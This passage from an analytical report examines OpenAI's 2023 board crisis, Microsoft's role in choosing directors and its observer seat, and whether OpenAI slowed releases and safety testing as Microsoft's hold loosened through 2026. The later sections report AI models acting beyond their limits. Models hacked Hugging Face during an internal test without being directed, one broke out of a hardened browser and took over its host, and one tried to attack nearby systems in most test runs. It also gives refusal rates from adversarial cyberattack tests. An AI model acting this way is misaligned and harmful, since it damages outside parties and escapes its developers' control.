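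The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back. Resigning in protest might have meant giving up a fortune, but Scott publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at Microsoft with matching pay, so they could threaten to leave unless Altman returned at much less risk.

The board made things worse by explaining so little. Publicly, it said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". At a staff meeting, Sutskever said the dismissal was necessary to ensure AGI would benefit humanity, and some employees took this to mean that OpenAI was moving too fast. The next day, Brad Lightcap told staff the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. Platformer argues that the directors' silence let Altman become the hero of the story, and that they were right to worry about safety but failed as stewards of the organization.

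Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, objected to how the board handled his firing. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a process people could trust. The board had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to answer the accusations before acting.

Murati also described Microsoft as publicly hands-off and said employees had pushed for Altman's return themselves, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. "Hands-off" doesn't fit well, because Microsoft had publicly offered to hire Altman. Nadella was also helping Murati in the talks about his return, according to Holmes and Clark's *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board*. But Murati was well placed to judge her colleagues' mood, and the early resignations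 support her account of it.

The board would probably have struggled to keep Altman out even if Microsoft had done nothing. More employees might have accepted the decision if the directors had, on the first day, described the misreported safety approvals and the unreviewed test in India. They did not, so the staff revolted, and Microsoft offered them jobs.

### The texts about new directors

On 21 November, Altman was neither chief executive nor a director, but he was discussing OpenAI's next board by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports the names, which the court released during Nadella's testimony. These were among the people they discussed:

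| Candidate | Response from Microsoft's executives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella and Scott objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott and Nadella approved | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
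| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith objected | Joined in November 2023 |

GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". The phrase fits Greene and Gordon, but not Summers. Smith considered Summers too "mercurial" and so too risky. Altman said he would accept him to save OpenAI, then asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. Altman was inviting Microsoft's opinion on a decision that was not Microsoft's to make, as he had with the ChatGPT subscription ten months earlier, but this time the decision was not his either.

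Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire. Bret Taylor, who became chair, said the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both statements seem true. But the directors were choosing their successors while nearly all their staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, so they had good reason to avoid candidates Nadella disliked. On the first day, before Altman sent these texts, Microsoft's executives had also considered replacing directors.

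Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, exaggerated when he told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors. On the three-member board that took over, Adam D'Angelo was already a director, Smith had argued against Summers, and no published text shows Microsoft proposing Taylor.

Nadella said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. OpenAI had an ordinary reason for caution, since a director with ties to Google or Amazon would learn its plans. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman had left the board earlier in 2023 to avoid a conflict with his own AI company. But Nadella's stated concern was about Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, and a director who had run Google's cloud business might have helped it find a second supplier, which Microsoft would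 have had little reason to welcome.

Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions for the board came from a safety background. Nadella answered that he "didn't think safety was the problem" and wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI did not "blow up". His view that safety wasn't the problem was reasonable given what the directors and their new chief executive had said in public. But Microsoft's advice would have produced a steadier board with no specialist in AI risk.

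### The observer seat

OpenAI announced on 29 November that its board would have a non-voting observer from Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft 'Non-Voting Observer' Status*. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft had pushed for this after the dismissal. Microsoft gave the role to one of its executives, Dee Templeton.

A board observer cannot block a decision but can hear about it in advance, which Microsoft had been unable to do when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November. A board that wanted to dismiss him again would have had to meet without Templeton, Microsoft's observer, or accept that Microsoft might find out. At a hearing in 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Templeton had listened to the directors without reporting back. "What would the point be," the judge asked. No published evidence shows what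 Templeton heard or passed on.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, saying that OpenAI had improved its governance and no longer needed an observer. ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat* links the decision to growing antitrust scrutiny of partnerships between AI companies. The arrangement lasted a little over seven months, so it can explain very little about OpenAI's conduct after it ended.

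### Launches and safety reviews afterwards

Shear's first public statement is strong evidence that the dismissal was not an attempt to stop OpenAI from selling products. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He had good reason to reassure customers and staff that day, but it would have been foolish to claim support that the directors could deny. OpenAI would probably have continued to launch products under Shear, though perhaps more slowly.

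No published account identifies a product that OpenAI released sooner, or a safety review that it skipped, because Altman came back. The safety teams lost their separate status in 2024, but nobody has shown that Microsoft asked for this. A shortage that predated the crisis could also explain the superalignment team's complaint about computing power.

The loss of oversight was more definite inside the boardroom. Toner and McCauley, who had found out about the misreported GPT-4 approvals and the India test, left the board as part of the settlement. Their successors had more business experience but, at first, less knowledge of AI safety. They also joined knowing that almost all the staff had sided with Altman. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the board's safety committee.

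After the crisis, investors who had no part in Microsoft's offer also put pressure on OpenAI to weaken the board's power. Fortune (2025) reported that they told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's directors to be able to endanger their money again, and that he came to see a new corporate structure as essential for raising more.

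## Did OpenAI slow down once Microsoft's hold loosened?

OpenAI did not slow down as Microsoft's hold loosened in 2025 and early 2026. It gave some safety testers less time and released new models more often. It did slow down in the summer of 2026, after its models hacked another company, but no published account links that decision to the partnership.

This is evidence against the view that Microsoft was the main cause of OpenAI's haste. Its strength depends on how independent of Microsoft OpenAI really became and what other laboratories were doing at the time.

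### How the hold loosened

Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It then accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere if it offered Microsoft the business first. Microsoft (2025) also announced that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission to build, and its API still ran only on Azure.

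Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with new partners. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts confirmed that it had built AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to build it sooner.

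In February 2026 OpenAI took new funding and announced a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft responded in a joint statement with OpenAI that its own terms had not changed and that it was still the only cloud provider for most API access to OpenAI's models. It gave up this position in an amendment on 27 April, which let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. The companies also capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments and agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 however far OpenAI's technology progressed, which removed the financial reason to hurry toward AGI.

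These changes let OpenAI buy computing from Microsoft's competitors and sell through them, which made it less dependent on Microsoft. They did not directly affect launch dates. But if the need to please Microsoft had been rushing OpenAI, it should have slowed down during 2025 and slowed further by the spring of 2026.

### Less time for safety tests

OpenAI spent six months in 2022 and 2023 on safety work for GPT-4, the longest it is known to have spent before a launch. Azure was its only cloud supplier at the time, and OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment for much of that period. OpenAI could therefore take its time releasing a model even when it depended heavily on Microsoft.

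OpenAI was less patient with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. The launch was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it had published in 2023 for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fit the tests into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

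OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that a week was enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

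The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But it also suggests that the leaders cared more about keeping the date than about releasing that particular model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, knew in advance that it would have little time to study them.

None of the people quoted attributed the date to Microsoft. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, said OpenAI had repeatedly done "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, which suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case.

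OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the eight people the Financial Times spoke to described less thorough tests with fewer resources. The accounts attribute the hurry to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and Musk's xAI.

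Microsoft had given up its exclusivity only three months earlier, too recently to have had much effect. Still, the testers reported having less time than before, and if Microsoft had been the one rushing them, they should have had more once its hold loosened.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. The six months included making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it. GPT-4 was also a large advance on its predecessor, and a company can reasonably spend less time on a smaller update. But these differences don't explain why OpenAI's own testers thought they had too little time.

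When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework. That answers only part of the complaint, because a company can require the right tests and still allow too little time for them. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

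OpenAI was more careful that summer with a model it planned to let people download. It postponed the release twice, the second time indefinitely, and Altman said it needed time for more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI had argued since 2020 that it could not take back a published model, so a mistake would have been permanent. It also had little financial reason to hurry, since it could not charge for each use of a model that people ran on their own computers.

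### The December 2025 memo

On 1 December 2025, five weeks after the October agreement, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had just released Gemini 3, a model strong enough to threaten ChatGPT's lead. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) adds that he wanted it to be faster, more reliable and easier to personalize. To free people for this, he postponed work on advertising and AI agents. OpenAI had been counting on the postponed projects to break even by 2030, according to a Fortune article (2025).

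The memo helps separate the desire for profit from the pressure to keep up with rivals, two motives that usually lead to the same decisions. Altman delayed advertising, giving up short-term revenue, to keep users from moving to Google. That would have been an odd choice if OpenAI had mainly been chasing money for its investors, so he was responding to race pressure. Keeping those users was also a commercial aim, since OpenAI could charge them or show them advertisements later. Even so, OpenAI feared a rival just as much after becoming much more independent of Microsoft as it had when making its decisions in 2022.

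OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. It must have been working on the model well before the memo, though Altman may have brought the launch forward. The numbered releases around that time came quickly:

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
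| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

It is hard to find any sign that OpenAI slowed down once Microsoft, its main investor, had less power over it. In the six months after the October agreement, OpenAI released five numbered models, on average about 40 days apart, compared with almost 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This comparison overstates the change, because OpenAI released models under other names during those 29 months, such as GPT-4o and o3, and the later updates were smaller. The table doesn't show how long OpenAI tested each model.

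One of these releases, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to another dispute about safety checks. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. Safety experts said this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developers or working against their intentions), and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed that its framework required them in this case. The dispute arose when Microsoft had less power over OpenAI than at any time since 2019.

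### The slowdown of summer 2026

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. MacRumors (2026) reports that nobody had directed the attack. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would also slow work on its next model, Astra. The model had not taken part in the attack, but OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its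 own models over such concerns.

A model meets the critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached this level. Testers had watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of the computer running it.

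OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards on the model, GPT-6 Astra. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and gave the models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

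OpenAI did slow down. It stopped expensive work, followed a written rule and improved its safeguards before launching Astra. But the slowdown was short, with only 27 days between the announcement and the release, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Nobody outside the company knows how much earlier it would otherwise have released Astra, because it had not announced a release date.

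By September, OpenAI was releasing models less often than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face explains this slowdown much better than Microsoft's loosened hold does, even though the slowdown came about three months after the April amendment. OpenAI had kept up its pace through two earlier reductions in Microsoft's power, and it slowed within weeks of discovering that its models could break into a real company.

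The US government may also have contributed. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, had twice improvised regulation that summer, first of Anthropic's models and then of GPT-5.6. If OpenAI expected officials to intervene, it had a reason to be careful before they did.

Greater independence may still have made it easier for OpenAI to delay. In 2022 it needed Microsoft's next investment, but by 2026 it had other investors and suppliers, so a month's delay was less likely to endanger its funding. This modestly supports the critics, though no published message shows OpenAI reasoning this way.

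### Altman calls for a slower pace

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also adopt one of Amodei's measures, letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

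Altman expected the change to require some sacrifice from OpenAI, but thought it was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. He also told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry should put egos and competition aside. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to go public that year while it continued its safety work. That decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than Altman's posts, because a public offering could have raised a great deal of money.

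OpenAI's next steps were less clear-cut. On 29 September it added "dots", AI agents that run all the time, to its safety documentation for Astra. It withheld another model that autumn over safety concerns, but brought GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's paying users in November. OpenAI could fairly answer that pacing is about how fast models become more capable, and that it built dots on existing capabilities. Someone who thinks OpenAI is too commercial would still find little change, because a company can develop its most powerful models more slowly while selling new products at the same rate.

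Its research was also speeding up. In early September OpenAI described how it was using AI to accelerate its own work, while Jakub Pachocki, by then its chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A laboratory may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone, so the two positions are not quite contradictory.

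Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why a laboratory might not slow down alone. Each might prefer a slower race, but the first to slow down risks losing to the rest. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He wanted the laboratories to coordinate. If he was right that the race was the cause, a less demanding investor would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

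### How free of Microsoft was OpenAI?

OpenAI's contracts gave it more freedom after 2025, but its financial ties to Microsoft grew. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026). In the following quarter, Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average and more than it earned from search and advertising, Bishop reports.

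CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft had by then paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Its 27 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion at the price set in October 2025. The two companies now depended on each other, since about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, according to Corden (2026).

Microsoft had less power to influence OpenAI's choices after October 2025, but the new company may have given it a stronger interest in OpenAI's rapid growth. Under the old terms, the most Microsoft could collect was capped, and the cap rose by 20 percent a year, which gave it a reason to wait. As an ordinary shareholder, it has no such limit and can gain as soon as other investors expect OpenAI to earn more.

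In return for more independence, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Together with its $38 billion contract with Amazon, that came to $288 billion, many times its annual revenue. OpenAI would spread the cost over several years, but it could pay only by selling far more or by raising more money. In 2022 it had needed to show one investor that it could bring in $100 million, but by late 2025 it needed far higher sales to pay its suppliers, even without pressure from Microsoft.

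As Microsoft's hold loosened, OpenAI came to depend on several companies instead of one, and its need for money did not shrink. The new investors had their own demands, including a weaker nonprofit board. OpenAI was also preparing to go public before it postponed the plan, and companies going public usually want to show fast growth.

Having more suppliers of computing power could also have let OpenAI release models more often without rushing any of them. The company had been short of computing power for years, and a laboratory with more processors can train and test more models at once. The shorter gaps between models in 2025 and 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of haste than the testers' complaints.

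The evidence about Microsoft's behaviour is also thinner for these years. Most of the private messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit date from 2023 or earlier. If Nadella pressed Altman about a launch in 2025, the public would probably not know.

### Laboratories without Microsoft

Google can pay for its AI research with its search profits, so it doesn't need an outside investor. It held back its Meena chatbot in 2020, then rushed to respond to ChatGPT in December 2022. Enough fear of a competitor can therefore make a company rush even when it doesn't depend on anyone else's money. OpenAI felt that fear three years later, when Google released Gemini 3.

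Google is an imperfect comparison because it was partly reacting to Microsoft, whose money had helped pay for the models behind ChatGPT. But Google panicked two months before Microsoft released the new Bing.

Anthropic took most of its early outside money from sources other than Microsoft, including Amazon and Google, and its founders had left OpenAI partly because they wanted more caution. In February 2026 it weakened its promise to pause the training of powerful models if it could not control them. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", Axios reports. Anthropic had been more cautious than OpenAI about launching its first chatbot, so its retreat is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment without Microsoft's involvement.

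Anthropic remained cautious in some ways. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, and described the release as "deliberately more conservative". Its models also attacked outside systems in tests, as did Meta's, according to MacRumors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some of its training by early September. The two companies therefore slowed at about the same time and after similar incidents, although only OpenAI had just amended its contract with Microsoft. This makes the April amendment an even less likely explanation for OpenAI's slowdown.

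Anthropic's backers complicate the comparison. Amazon and Google sell cloud computing, as Microsoft does, and profit when people use Anthropic's models heavily. If Anthropic became hastier, it may have been responding to competitors, its backers or the cost of its computing. Microsoft has also been a backer since November 2025, when it announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in one quarter of 2026.

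Judging by Google and Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have hurried with a different investor too. Competition was enough to make Google hurry, and Anthropic cited it when weakening its promise. But this comparison can't measure how much Microsoft added to the pressure, because the laboratories kept reacting to one another. If Microsoft's money let OpenAI launch ChatGPT a year earlier, it also made Google and Anthropic hurry sooner, and comparing OpenAI with them would understate Microsoft's influence. A fairer test would compare how many days each laboratory spent testing each model, but none of them regularly publishes that figure.
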